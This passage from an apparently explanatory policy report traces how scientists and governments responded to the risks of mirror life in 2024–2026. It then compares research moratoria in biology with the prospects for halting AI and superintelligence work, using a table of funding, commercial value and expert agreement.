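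Other scientists largely agreed about the danger. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar appeal after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the recombinant DNA conference there. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the warning and supported its main findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In March 2026, the United Nations Secretary-General's scientific advisers concluded that laboratories had already built several of the parts needed for mirror life, including mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. They advised putting responsible policy in place well before anyone can make it, according to the United Nations University.

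The US government went further in July 2026, when a footnote in its policy on high-risk biology added the creation of mirror organisms to the gain-of-function work that agencies may never fund. The policy does not restrict purely computational research, so a federally funded scientist could in most cases still design parts of a mirror organism on a computer. No government had passed a law against mirror life by September 2026, according to Huxiu, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it yet.

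Most of the disagreement is about research leading up to mirror life. Single mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and they may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Work that falls between single molecules and whole mirror cells is harder to judge. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could produce mirror drugs cheaply but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Slides presented to the US National Academies argue that nobody should fund or develop the "key enabling technologies" for mirror life either.

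Two of the 38 scientists, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, have since asked for a more careful public debate about these earlier technologies than an argument over a ban allows. They did so with three colleagues in a July 2025 essay listed by the Center for Genetics and Society. A working group is also preparing recommendations on where governments should set limits. Its four leaders include the president of the European Research Council, which is a major public funder, and the head of a Chinese research institute, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*.

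*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that some scientists doubt anyone could make a mirror organism soon. In November, Glickstein (2026) repeated the usual estimate of 10 to 30 years in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*. The European Commission's ethics advisers see this lead time as a reason to act early. They argue in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research* that prevention is better than trying to contain a self-replicating organism afterwards.

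Scientists and funders agreed unusually quickly about mirror life, but their agreement is untested. Only a handful of groups were pursuing mirror life, no company was selling it, and researchers who gave it up could move to related work. The agreement will be harder to keep if mirror ribosomes become valuable to drug companies.

### How these cases compare with AI

In RAND's *AI Governance* (2024), Michael Vermeer compared AI with genetic engineering, nuclear technology, the internet and encryption. The table compares AI with the biological cases, including recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research.

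| Case | Who paid | How easily officials could identify the work | Commercial value at the time | Agreement among experts | How far the work had advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mostly governments | Easily | Small but about to grow | Broad support for a short stop | A few groups could do it |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 and 2025 | Mostly governments | Easily for the riskiest flu work, poorly elsewhere | Very little | Divided | Several groups had done it |
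| Embryonic stem cells, 2001 | Companies and donors, then NIH | Easily, from the date of each cell line | Uncertain but promising | Most scientists in the field opposed the limit | Dozens of cell lines, no treatments |
| Heritable gene editing, 2015–2019 | Universities, governments and private sources | Easily if someone reported it | Small | Broad opposition to births, divided over a moratorium | Embryo experiments, then three births |
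| Mirror life, 2024–2026 | Governments and foundations | Easily for whole organisms, less so for their parts | None for organisms, some for mirror drugs | Broad opposition to creating it | Probably 10–30 years away |
| AI, 2026 | Mostly companies | Easily for large training runs, poorly for ideas | Enormous | Wide concern, little agreement on a remedy | In everyday use |

AI researchers agree more about the danger than about what to do. In July 2026 a United Nations panel of 40 scientists found that nobody can currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Shein, 2026, *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*). That finding is much weaker than the statement on mirror life, in which researchers named something nobody should build and told funders not to fund it.

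AI is a worse candidate for a funding halt than any of the biological cases, judged by who funds the work and who profits from it. Stem-cell researchers replaced much of their federal money even though their field had no treatments to sell, and AI companies already earn billions of dollars from their products.

Superintelligence taken by itself looks more like mirror life. It does not exist yet, many experts oppose building it under present conditions, and a funder could refuse to support any project that aims to create it. This would have almost no effect on universities, since hardly any of them have such a project.

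The comparison with mirror life is less helpful for the research leading up to the danger. Drug companies can use mirror molecules without making a mirror bacterium, so governments can stop research well short of the organism and keep most of the benefits. AI companies have no obvious place to stop, because the improvements that make a model better at writing software or planning experiments may also bring it closer to superintelligence. Each improvement is worth money, and nobody knows which one will make a model too dangerous.
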